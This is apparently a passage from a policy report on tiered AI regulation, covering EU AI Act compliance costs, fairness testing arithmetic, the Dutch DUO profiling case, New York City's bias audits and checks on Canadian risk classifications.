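The official EU cost estimates date from April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) assumed that an average high-risk system was worth about €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500.

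A study for the Commission also gave a higher figure of about €29,000 a year for one AI product, or 17% of €170,000. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the study, explains that this upper estimate does not deduct the cost of what companies would do anyway. The study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would bear the costs. CEPS accused the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, of applying the 17% to all AI investment to get a total of more than €30 billion.

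The larger dispute was over the cost of quality management systems. The centre's Ben Mueller said that setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Commission staff replied that they had left this cost out because most companies making AI systems already had one, so including it would be "misleading". A medical device manufacturer may already have such a system, but a start-up with eight employees and one CV-ranking product is less likely to.

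More recent figures vary just as widely. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission but doesn't identify the document. The estimate covers systems that already follow product-safety and quality management rules, so other providers should expect to pay more. SoftwareSeni puts the cost at €193,000 to €319,000 for a provider that has to set up quality management, plus €150,000 a year.

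Bauer Group, which has published its own compliance planning, expects quality management to take only 40 to 80 hours. At the €120 an hour implied by its other figures, that would cost less than €10,000, about a twentieth of SoftwareSeni's lowest estimate. All these figures are forecasts because the requirements do not apply yet. A provider should first work out which parts of a quality management system it already has, because this affects the total more than anything else.

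### The jump in cost at a tier boundary

Under the AI Act, compliance costs jump at the high-risk line. A provider whose system is just below the line may pay almost nothing, while one whose system is just above it has to meet the full set of requirements. A small change to a product, or to its description, can therefore save a provider tens or hundreds of thousands of euros.

The cost of assurance at higher tiers gives companies an incentive to keep their products in lower ones, which is sometimes useful. A company that sells school admissions software might remove a feature that ranks children because it would make the product high-risk. If schools hardly need the ranking, removing it reduces both risk and cost. But the company could also keep the feature and call it "sorting", which would save the same money without reducing the risk to children.

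Some companies will not launch products that need too much assurance. Bauer Group's rule is to approve minimal-risk products automatically, consider high-risk ones that it can assess itself, and keep any product that needs an outside assessment off the EU market. It also rejects products whose compliance effort would exceed 15% of their contribution margin (revenue minus variable costs) over three years.

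Under the second rule, assurance costs are hardest on small products. For a high-risk product that already complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Bauer Group expects to pay €14,400 to €28,800 once and €8,000 to €16,000 a year. The three-year total is €38,400 to €76,800, so to meet the rule the product would need a three-year margin of at least €256,000 at the low estimate or €512,000 at the high one. A tool for a few specialist clinics might never earn that much, even if it were safer than what the clinics use now.

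One remedy is to have more tiers with smaller steps between them. Canada spreads its requirements over four levels, so a department that moves up one level keeps most of its existing duties and adds a few. But four levels have three boundaries, and each is another score that departments have a reason to stay below.

Lowering the fixed cost avoids this problem. Bauer Group estimates that a high-risk system takes 268 to 536 hours of compliance work, but only about 120 to 240 if the product already meets the Cyber Resilience Act, because much of the documentation and security evidence serves both laws. Regulators could also reduce the work by accepting the same evidence under several laws and publishing templates that small providers can reuse. This would make the jump in cost at the tier boundary smaller without reducing testing for any high-risk system.

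## Directing fairness assurance by tier

A system can be seriously unfair while doing little harm to any one person, because unfairness often consists of many small harms that fall mainly on one group. Severity scales come mostly from physical safety and may rate each of these harms as minor.

Suppose a benefits system decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 95% of them right. A mistake delays a payment by a month, which most severity tables would class as minor and reversible. But the error rate is 4% for the 90,000 claimants born in the country and 14% for the 10,000 born abroad. The average barely shows this gap because nine in ten claimants were born in the country. If a new version cut the error rate to 3% for the larger group but raised it to 20% for the smaller one, total mistakes would fall from 5,000 to 4,700, and a test of average accuracy would count that as an improvement.

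A scoring scheme can reduce this problem by rating the error rate of the worst-served group. Canada's questionnaire covers how well a system performs for clients with a range of identity factors, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Lists have a different gap, because everyday conversational uses usually fall in the bottom tier, where few rules require anyone to look for bias. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that bias audits and regulation concentrate on consequential uses such as hiring, although language models can also stereotype people in everyday conversations.

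### What fairness assurance involves

Reviewers usually start with the data. They check whether the records cover every group the system will judge, and whether past discrimination has distorted them. If inspectors used to visit one district more often than others, it will have more recorded fraud even if its residents cheat no more often, and a model trained on those records will direct inspectors there again. Reviewers also look for proxies, which are neutral-looking facts that correlate with a protected characteristic. For example, a postcode can correlate with ethnicity.

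Assessors compare how often people in different groups get a favourable outcome and how often the system is wrong about them. Consulting the people affected can uncover problems that the data do not show, such as relatives who share an address repeatedly setting off a fraud check. Appeals let people challenge wrong decisions and give the organisation evidence of errors. But the people a system treats worst may be the least likely to appeal, so a low number of appeals does not prove that errors are rare.

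### Two measures that can disagree

The selection-rate ratio is the share of a group that a system selects, divided by the highest share it selects from any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination.

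The difference in error rates is the gap between groups in how often a system makes a particular mistake. For a benefits system, the most important mistake is usually refusing someone who qualifies. The table shows both measures for two imaginary systems, each with 1,000 applicants per group.

| | System 1, group A | System 1, group B | System 2, group A | System 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
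| Applicants who qualify | 500 | 500 | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants approved | 450 | 350 | 540 | 360 |
| Unqualified applicants approved | 50 | 150 | 40 | 60 |
| Total approved | 500 | 500 | 580 | 420 |
| Qualified applicants refused | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

System 1 has a selection-rate ratio of 1, but it refuses qualified people in group B three times as often as those in group A. System 2 makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, but its ratio is 0.72 (420 ÷ 580), below four-fifths.

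This conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Let *q* be the share of a group that qualifies, *r* the share of qualified people whom the system refuses, and *a* the share of unqualified people whom it approves. Then:

selection rate = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

If *r* and *a* are the same for both groups, their selection rates differ by (*q*A − *q*B)(1 − *r* − *a*). For System 2 this is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the groups qualify equally often or if *r* + *a* = 1. A system with *r* + *a* = 1 is useless because it approves unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. When qualification rates differ, a useful system cannot equalise both selection rates and error rates, though it may come close enough to pass a lenient threshold on each.

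Calculating error rates also requires knowing who really qualified. A benefits office can recheck a file, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Selection rates can be calculated without this information, which helps explain why hiring audits rely on them. A reviewer who can calculate both should report both, and investigate why the groups differ before deciding that either result is acceptable.

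### Fairness duties in Canada and the EU

Canada's directive requires bias testing at every impact level. A department that buys proprietary software must also preserve the government's right to test it for an audit or investigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Otherwise, a vendor could refuse to let anyone check a system for bias after a complaint.

Gender-based Analysis Plus is mandatory only from Level II. It examines how a programme affects people according to sex and other characteristics such as ethnicity, age and disability, and it can reveal problems that a bias test misses. For example, a bias test might show equal approval rates among applicants, while the analysis could show that homeless people were unable to apply because the form required a permanent address.

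The level that triggers this analysis comes from a questionnaire that also covers equality. Unknown answers get the lowest score, so not knowing an answer can help keep a system in Level I, where the department doesn't have to do the analysis that would supply it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat encourages departments to involve their diversity and inclusion specialists when completing the questionnaire, which should make this less likely.

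The AI Act applies its bias rules to the high-risk tier. Providers must examine their data for biases that could endanger people, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use if they are public bodies, are private companies that provide public services, or use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain.

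An ordinary private employer that uses CV-ranking software is not on that list. The provider has to check its data for bias, but the employer does not have to assess the effects of setting its own cut-off score or applying the software to an unusual pool of applicants. The 2026 amendments did not change this, though they made the assessment easier for the deployers that must do it by letting them refer to a data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it.

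### Using sensitive data to detect bias

An organisation needs to know people's ethnicity to compare outcomes by ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The original AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a specific legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias.

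In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union extended that legal basis to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias could shut some groups out of public services.

The organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must not let other parties access the data, which could complicate an independent audit. The auditor might have to work with aggregate results or design tests for the organisation's staff to run.

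The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Below the high-risk tier, a company that suspects it would find discrimination may now lawfully test for it, but it may also choose not to find out. Voluntary testing is therefore likely to be most common among companies that expect a good result.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a system approves 80% of one group and 75% of another. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to detect the difference:

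*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The first number, 1.96, sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of wrongly finding a difference when the two rates are equal. The second, 0.84, sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.75, the result is 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 people per group.

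With only 100 people per group, the test would have about a 13% chance of detecting the difference. Even if the sample showed exactly 80% and 75%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 17-point disadvantage for the second group to a 7-point advantage. Finding "no significant difference" in such a test is therefore little evidence of fairness. Reviewers should report the interval, which shows how large a gap they could have missed.

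A 5-point gap also passes the four-fifths rule easily, since 75 ÷ 80 is 0.94. But if an agency decides 50,000 claims a year, half from each group, the gap means 1,250 more refusals in the second group.

Small groups are hardest to protect this way. If the second group makes up 2% of applicants, the large comparison group reduces the number needed from the second group to about 600, but the agency would still need about 30,000 applications to get them. A small programme might take a decade to receive that many. The agency could combine several years of data, though the system may change in the meantime. Reading individual files and talking to members of the group will often reveal more than a statistical test.

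The work required depends heavily on the fairness measure. Once an agency has recorded each person's group, a computer can compare approval rates across all its decisions in seconds, so even a lightly funded tier can include this check. Comparing error rates means rechecking files. Detecting a difference between wrongful refusal rates of 20% and 25% takes the same 1,090 people per group, all of whom must have qualified. At 20 minutes a file, rechecking 2,180 files would take about 730 hours, far more than the 50 hours each high-risk system received in the previous section's tiered split.

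It would be sensible to compare outcomes across groups automatically in every tier and review a system more closely when the gap is large. This comparison would miss a system like System 1, which has equal approval rates across groups but unequal error rates, so the upper tiers also need files to be rechecked. Reviewers can recheck 150 files in fifty hours, which is enough to detect a very large difference in error rates but not a moderate one.

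### Fraud checks on Dutch students

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate for fraud. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some falsely claim to have moved out. The profile scored students on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Caseworkers then used the score and further criteria to choose which students inspectors would visit at home.

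Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) explains that all three facts correlated with ethnicity, although none is directly about it. Students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get a high risk score. The profile also gave vocational students higher scores than university students, which Amnesty International considers discrimination by social and economic status. The profile's designers had relied on experience and "common sense", and DUO never evaluated whether it had unintended effects.

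People made the bias worse after the algorithm had run. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that even among students with low risk scores, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often. Testing the algorithm alone would therefore have underestimated the discrimination. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that 97% of the students in court cases over the checks had a migration background, and that DUO lost a quarter of the cases. DUO could have found both warning signs in its own appeals.

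*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) covers 298,882 students who received grants in 2014 and 2019. Neither the auditors nor DUO had data on each student's migration background, so Statistics Netherlands supplied totals for groups of students. The auditors could then compare groups without anyone receiving a list of students by origin. Other agencies could use the same method before launching a system.

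About 10,000 students had to repay grants or pay fines, and inspectors visited another 12,000 who faced no financial consequences. The government has accepted liability and is offering €2,000 to each student in the first group and €500 to each in the second. It has set aside €80 million, half of it for running the scheme. Some students told the government that the measures had damaged their mental health, although each visit might have looked like a minor intrusion on a severity scale.

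### Which tier DUO's profile would have received

The tier depends on the scheme, and in three of the four schemes below the profile might escape classification altogether.

| Scheme | Likely result for DUO's profile | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, or outside the Act | Whether a fixed formula with three criteria is an AI system |
| Canada's directive | In scope, probably Level I or II | How officials answer questions about equality without data on origin |
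| US memorandum | High-impact, or outside the rules | Whether the profile is AI, and whether the score is a principal basis for an action |
| New South Wales framework | High-risk, if the agency assesses it | Whether the agency treats the profile as AI |

Under the AI Act, the use would probably match the entry on public benefits, and profiling would rule out an exemption. But people chose the profile's three criteria, and the Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. In 2024, Amnesty International considered it unclear whether the profile would qualify as an AI system. A second Dutch scandal, over childcare benefits, involved a self-learning algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. It fits the Act's definition much better. The childcare algorithm could therefore fall in the Act's strictest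 legal tier and the profile in no tier, even though they discriminated in similar ways.

Canada's directive would apply, since it covers rules-based systems that assist human judgement. But a formula with three inputs would probably score few of the points for data and algorithms, which together make up 41% of the scale. At Level II, DUO would have needed an expert review and a Gender-based Analysis Plus, either of which might have raised doubts about the distance criterion. At Level I, it would have needed only the bias test, which could not have compared students by origin without outside data.

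In the US, an agency could argue that inspectors' findings, not the score, were the principal basis for taking a grant away. Others could respond that the home visit was itself an action with a significant effect, and that the score helped determine who received one. In New South Wales, the use would probably be high-risk under the gate questions because home visits inherently affect privacy.

Some critics think no tier is strict enough. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk profiling unless they can guarantee it does not discriminate. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

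### New York City's bias audits

The best evidence on compulsory bias audits comes from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must report selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

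Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The law does not cover all such software, and employers decide for themselves whether it covers theirs. An employer can conclude that it does not if the tool's output never outweighs other criteria or overrules a person. To an outsider, a missing audit may therefore indicate either a violation or a tool that the law does not cover.

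In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons that included race rather than sex alone. The law does not require any action when a ratio is this low. The formula also caused confusion, since 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

Missing data make the better-looking results doubtful too. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the earlier example with 100 men and 100 women, another 50 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be from 27% (40 of 150) to 60% (90 of 150), and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data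 are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on very few people, but it often removed Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants from the results. For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 10% could publish equal rates above the median even if almost everyone it interviews is white.

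Some audits had little connection to real hiring. Auditors may combine data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. They may also use test data when real data are too scarce, as they did in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

The latest official review, by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Enforcement relies on complaints, but 75% of the staff's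 test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department, so the system can hardly work.

The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has also received more money and staff under a new commissioner and become more aggressive in general. Stronger enforcement could lead more employers to publish their audits as required, but it would not stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.5 and continuing to use the tool. Any challenge to the discrimination itself would fall under separate laws, which the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces.

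## Checking whether classifications can be trusted

Most risk tiers depend on self-assessment, as does whether New York City's bias audit law applies. Gasiola and colleagues note that providers and deployers classify their own systems under the AI Act, and Canadian departments fill in the questionnaire for theirs. Somebody therefore has to check the classifications as well as the systems.

### Why classifications go wrong

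A higher tier usually burdens the people who classify the system. For a Canadian department, moving from Level II to Level III means a person has to make every final decision, which could cancel the savings that justified the automation. The higher tier benefits claimants and applicants, who don't help fill in the form. Deadlines add to the pressure, because a project manager who discovers a month before launch that the system needs another approval has a strong reason to reinterpret the questions in a way that gives a lower tier.

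Vague terms cause errors even when nobody has a motive to misclassify. Schnitzer and colleagues watched 11 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff use an online tool to classify their own AI projects under the AI Act, then had 67 others use the tool alone. People in the first group struggled to decide whether they had an "AI system". The term "safety component" was also hard to apply, partly because the EU's Machinery Regulation defines it differently. An engineer who knows the machinery definition can apply it to the AI Act without noticing the mistake.

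In the larger group, 21 of the 67 participants had difficulty with particular questions. Nine people named the question about whether another EU law requires an outside assessment of the product. Answering it can take detailed knowledge of any of 20 laws. In the first group, several participants classified their system too high because, when they checked the list of banned practices, they considered how someone might misuse the system instead of what they intended it for.

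Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. Someone who misreads a term without noticing reports no difficulty, so many more people could have made a mistake than the 21 of 67 who reported difficulty.

Early in a project, some of the facts do not exist yet. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 university students fill in one of three impact assessment forms: Canada's, one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's. The students worked in small teams for one 80-minute class, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a user representative. They assessed an imaginary video chat agent meant either for general use or for first-round job interviews.

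Many students found that the one-paragraph product description lacked facts the form required, and one team "made a lot of assumptions" to fill the gaps. A student who used Microsoft's form said the answers could vary a lot depending on who completed it and when. Several students who used Canada's form could not understand how their answers were turned into a score. The choice of form also affected which harms people noticed. Five students who used Microsoft's form, which has a prompt about stereotyping, listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and nobody who used the other forms did.

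The students had no real organisation or product to draw on, and Canada has since revised its form. Johnson and Heidari also ran no significance tests. Their study shows how honest people can arrive at different answers, but not how often real teams choose the wrong tier.

### Honest disagreement and deliberate under-classification

One student wanted to revisit the Canadian form to see which alternative choices "would result in a lower score". A team could use this to design a safer system or to pick more convenient answers, and the completed form might look the same either way. It is therefore hard to tell a team's intent from a single form, but a large set of classifications can reveal a pattern.

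Suppose an independent reviewer reclassifies 100 systems and disagrees with the original tier for 20 of them. If the reviewer moves ten up and ten down, the likely cause is vague wording. If 18 of the 20 move up, chance is a poor explanation, because if moves in either direction were equally likely, 18 or more would go up only about once in 5,000 times.

A lean towards lower tiers doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because Canada's rule that unknown answers get the lowest score also lowers honest teams' scores. A more specific sign of cheating is a cluster of scores just below a cut-off, such as many systems with 80 to 84 points and few with 85 to 89. Reviewers should look for it in the raw scores, before the deduction for safeguards, because that deduction legitimately moves some systems to just below the cut-off.

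Earlier drafts can help show whether a system was deliberately under-classified. If a product description changed from "ranks applicants" to "sorts applicants" after a meeting about compliance costs, and the software stayed the same, the change probably had little to do with accuracy. An organisation that keeps every version of a classification can find such changes. It can then clarify vague terms with better definitions and examples, and where the under-classification was deliberate, take the decision away from the team that benefits from it.

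### How often classifiers agree

High agreement between two classifiers can mean very little if most systems belong in one tier. For *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two researchers sorted 138 possible uses of phones and wearable devices into unacceptable, high and low risk under the AI Act, and compared their answers with a language model's. They agreed with the model on 85% of the uses and took the rest, about 21, to a compliance expert.

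Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two classifiers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two classifiers each put a random 90% of systems in the low tier and 10% in the high tier. They would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so an observed agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.17. If they each split the systems evenly between the tiers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Reports of agreement should therefore include how many systems each classifier put in each tier.

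Four raters sorted the AI Act's 87 requirements by type, and Schnitzer and colleagues calculated a multi-rater kappa of 0.69 for their agreement. People with similar training can evidently apply shared categories fairly consistently. But these raters classified legal requirements rather than AI systems, and they had nothing to gain from any particular answer.

Software does about as well when the descriptions are clear. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a language model that could look up the Act's text classified generated scenarios, each of which stated the role, field, type of system, input data and intended use. The model found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk were high-risk. A real provider may describe its product less clearly, or in a way that hides a use the Act lists.

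Even specialists cannot always classify a system conclusively. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used legal expertise, a language model and manual checks to classify the riskiest use of each of 628 German AI start-ups. It could not conclusively place 69 of them (11%), and it classed 142 of the other 559 (25%) as high-risk. Depending on where the 69 belong, the high-risk share of all 628 could be anywhere from 23% to 34%.

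An earlier appliedAI study, *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (March 2023), found the risk class unclear for 40% of more than 100 company systems. It discusses the unclear cases under critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The fall from 40% to 11% may partly reflect a clearer law, since the first study used competing drafts of the Act. But the samples also differ, so the two figures don't measure a trend. Outsiders classified the systems in both studies, and start-ups judging their own products might have rated fewer of them high-risk.

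### What Canada's AI register leaves out

A public register should let outsiders spot systems in the wrong tier. Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. They counted systems by status, users, developer and use of personal information, then coded the descriptions for what departments wrote about data, uncertainty, training and human judgement.

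About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and 39% are already in production. About 21% use personal information, while the entries for another 24% do not specify data practices. The fields Das and colleagues list include each system's purpose, vendor and data sources, but not its impact level. They found few completed Algorithmic Impact Assessments among the entries.

Das and colleagues cite a separate study of 303 automated government tools in Canada, in which only 4%, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. Many of the others may not have needed one, because the directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions, and many tools transcribe meetings or search documents. But an outsider cannot tell which missing assessments are lawful, because departments do not have to explain in the register why a tool falls outside the directive.

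Some entries clearly deserve that explanation. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool helps flag high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about how officers review the flags. The tool has a much larger role if officers must stop everyone it flags than if they treat a flag as one clue among many.

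An applicant who searches the register for Chinook will also find no entry under that name. Chinook condenses visa files so that officers can decide them faster. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers relied on the condensed files and issued generic refusals. The immigration department says Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI.

Das and colleagues studied what departments disclosed, not how the systems work in practice, so their analysis can't show how many of the 409 systems are in the wrong tier. It shows only that the register gives outsiders little help in finding out.

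### Canada's visa triage system

Canada's immigration department uses a separate system to sort applications for temporary resident visas, which tourists and visiting relatives need. The Government of Canada released an impact assessment of the system in January 2022 and last modified the record in January 2025. The assessment rated the system Level II, "moderate impact". *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessment with the system's peer review and with what applicants wrote online.

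The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some routine applicants eligible. An officer still screens those applicants for admissibility, a separate test, and can reconsider their eligibility if new information turns up. The system cannot refuse anyone. Officers do not see its rules or its analysis of a file, a restriction that is meant to keep the system from influencing their judgement.

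In the assessment, the department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Its reasons were that the system only triages, automates only favourable decisions and follows immigration law. These safeguards are relevant, since a wrong automatic approval does not harm the applicant. But an officer deciding someone's eligibility may realise that the system did not approve that person, even without seeing the analysis.

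For the peer review, Canada's National Research Council examined how the department trained and tested its model, a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of simple splits. The reviewers called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear", supported retraining the model every three months and suggested trying more complex types of model. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain. The review focused mainly on modelling rather than on how officers work, so it provides little support for the claim that the system barely affects applicants' rights.

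Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration to find out how applicants experienced the process. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the posts in the three topics specific to temporary visas, about 5% of the total. Applicants used one another's cases to try to work out why officers had refused them and how much money in the bank was enough. One asked whether already having a US visa would speed things up.

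Many were preoccupied with waiting. One person reported that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Another, who was pregnant, wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but an earlier application for them had failed and she feared that a second refusal would hurt their chances later. The government could reverse such a refusal the following year, but that would be too late for her parents to attend the birth.

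Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment misses the harm done by delay. They also argue that triage mainly helps people with simple cases, who were already likely to get a visa. Whether that is true depends on how the department uses the time it saves. If officers spend it on the remaining files, applicants with complicated cases also wait less. If the department cuts staff instead, those applicants may wait as long as before.

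The Reddit posts cannot establish that the system caused any of these problems, and they are weak evidence that triage made the delays worse. People who are refused or kept waiting have more reason to post than people who got their visas quickly. The applicants rarely mentioned the algorithm, and officers made every refusal. Long waits could also come from a surge in applications or a change in policy. The posts are still good evidence that delay can do serious harm, which the department should have considered.

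### The same system under Annex III

In the EU, this system would almost certainly be high-risk. Annex III lists AI that helps authorities examine visa applications, and the system could not be exempted because it profiles applicants. Automating only approvals, the safeguard that mattered most in Canada, would not change the EU tier.

The two results differ because EU lawmakers classified visa examination as a whole, while Canadian officials scored one design for temporary visits and took account of what it cannot do. The lawmakers judged visa examination dangerous because a mistake can separate families or send someone back to danger. A Canadian system that automatically refused asylum seekers would be far more dangerous than this one, but it would be in the same EU tier.

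"High-risk" and "Level II" belong to different scales, so the comparison doesn't show that Canada under-classified the system. Of the two classifications, only Level II would require an expert review of this system.

The comparison also does not show that Level II was right. To judge that, the department could give officers a random sample of files without telling them which ones the system had approved, and compare their decisions with the system's. It could also publish approval rates and waiting times by nationality for the periods before and after it introduced triage. If applicants from some countries began to wait much longer while others waited less, "little to no impact" would be hard to defend.

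### Written reasons

The easiest check is to make the people who classify a system explain their answers. Only nine of the 65 risk questions in Canada's form ask for a long written explanation, according to Das and colleagues. Without an explanation, a "no" to a question about effects on health may mean that the team investigated and found none, or that nobody thought about it.

For each answer that could change the tier, the classifier should record the evidence, when it was collected and who supplied it. The classifier should also keep "unknown" answers visible, with a date for resolving each one, even if the scoring rule treats them as low. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat already tells departments to be ready to provide documentary evidence on request. Evidence is easier to collect when the team answers the question than two years later, when the people who chose the answer may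 have left.

Weak classifications are easier to challenge when the reasons for them are written down. Das and colleagues could challenge the visa system's "little to no impact" rating because the department had recorded its reasons. In the study by Schnitzer and colleagues, people who were unsure of an answer welcomed a text box for justifying it, so the extra work won't necessarily be unpopular.

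### A second classifier

A second person should classify the system from the same facts before seeing the first result. Someone who sees "Level I" at the top of the file will tend to look for reasons to agree. The second classifier should not work for the team that built the system or answer to the manager who wants to launch it.

Canada's peer reviewers partly fill this role, since the Government of Canada (2025) has them assess the questionnaire too. But they never see Level I systems, where under-classification does the most damage. The visa case also shows that technical experts may focus on the model, so the instructions should include a direct question about whether the tier is right.

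An organisation with hundreds of systems probably can't do two full classifications of each. It could reserve the second full classification for systems that are near a tier boundary or have several unknown answers, and use a language model as the second classifier for the rest. But a model given only the provider's description will repeat any mistake in it, so its agreement with the first classification is not independent confirmation. Seeing a demonstration of the product, or spending ten minutes with someone who uses it, may reveal more.

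When the two classifiers disagree, they should first find out whether they relied on different facts or interpreted a term differently. They can settle a factual dispute by checking the facts. If the dispute is about a term, someone should decide what it means and apply that meaning to every similar system.

### Publication

Publishing a system's classification and the reasons for it lets people object to it if they know something the classifiers do not. A visa applicant knows the harm a six-month delay causes, and an immigration lawyer who handles hundreds of refusals may notice that they all use the same wording.

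The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that Canadian agencies had published 22 impact assessments by August 2024. When an assessment is published also matters. A witness said in testimony on openparliament.ca that the only assessment they knew of for ArriveCAN, the app travellers used at the border during the pandemic, came a year and a half after the app was introduced. Publishing it then could no longer influence the decision to launch.

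A useful entry would give the system's tier, the reasons for it and the names that staff and the public use for the system. Departments should also list tools they consider out of scope, with a sentence explaining why. The immigration department could then list Chinook without conceding that it is AI, and critics could dispute the department's stated reason.

Some evidence has to stay private, such as the rules for detecting fraud. In the visa assessment, the department described its bias tests and audit records but did not publish many of the documents. An independent reviewer can read such documents and publish a conclusion, which is less convincing than the documents themselves but more convincing than the department's own assurance.

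### Random audits of the lowest tier

The lowest tier needs audits because it otherwise gets the least attention. It is important to pick systems at random, because if auditors examine only those that attract complaints, they will miss systems whose victims do not know software was involved, and they cannot estimate how many systems are in the wrong tier.

Suppose 5% of the systems in a large low tier belong in a higher one. The chance that a random sample of *n* systems includes none of them is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 systems this is about 5%, so an audit of that size has about a 95% chance of including at least one misplaced system. The sample has to grow quickly as misplaced systems become rarer.

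| Share of the tier that is misplaced | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A smaller tier needs a smaller sample. If eight of a tier's 150 systems are misplaced, a sample of 46 is enough. At four hours per system, the audit would take 184 hours, nearly twice what the organisation with 1,000 hours, described in an earlier section, used for its entire low tier. That organisation could spread the audit over two or three years, but it would then take longer to discover a problem.

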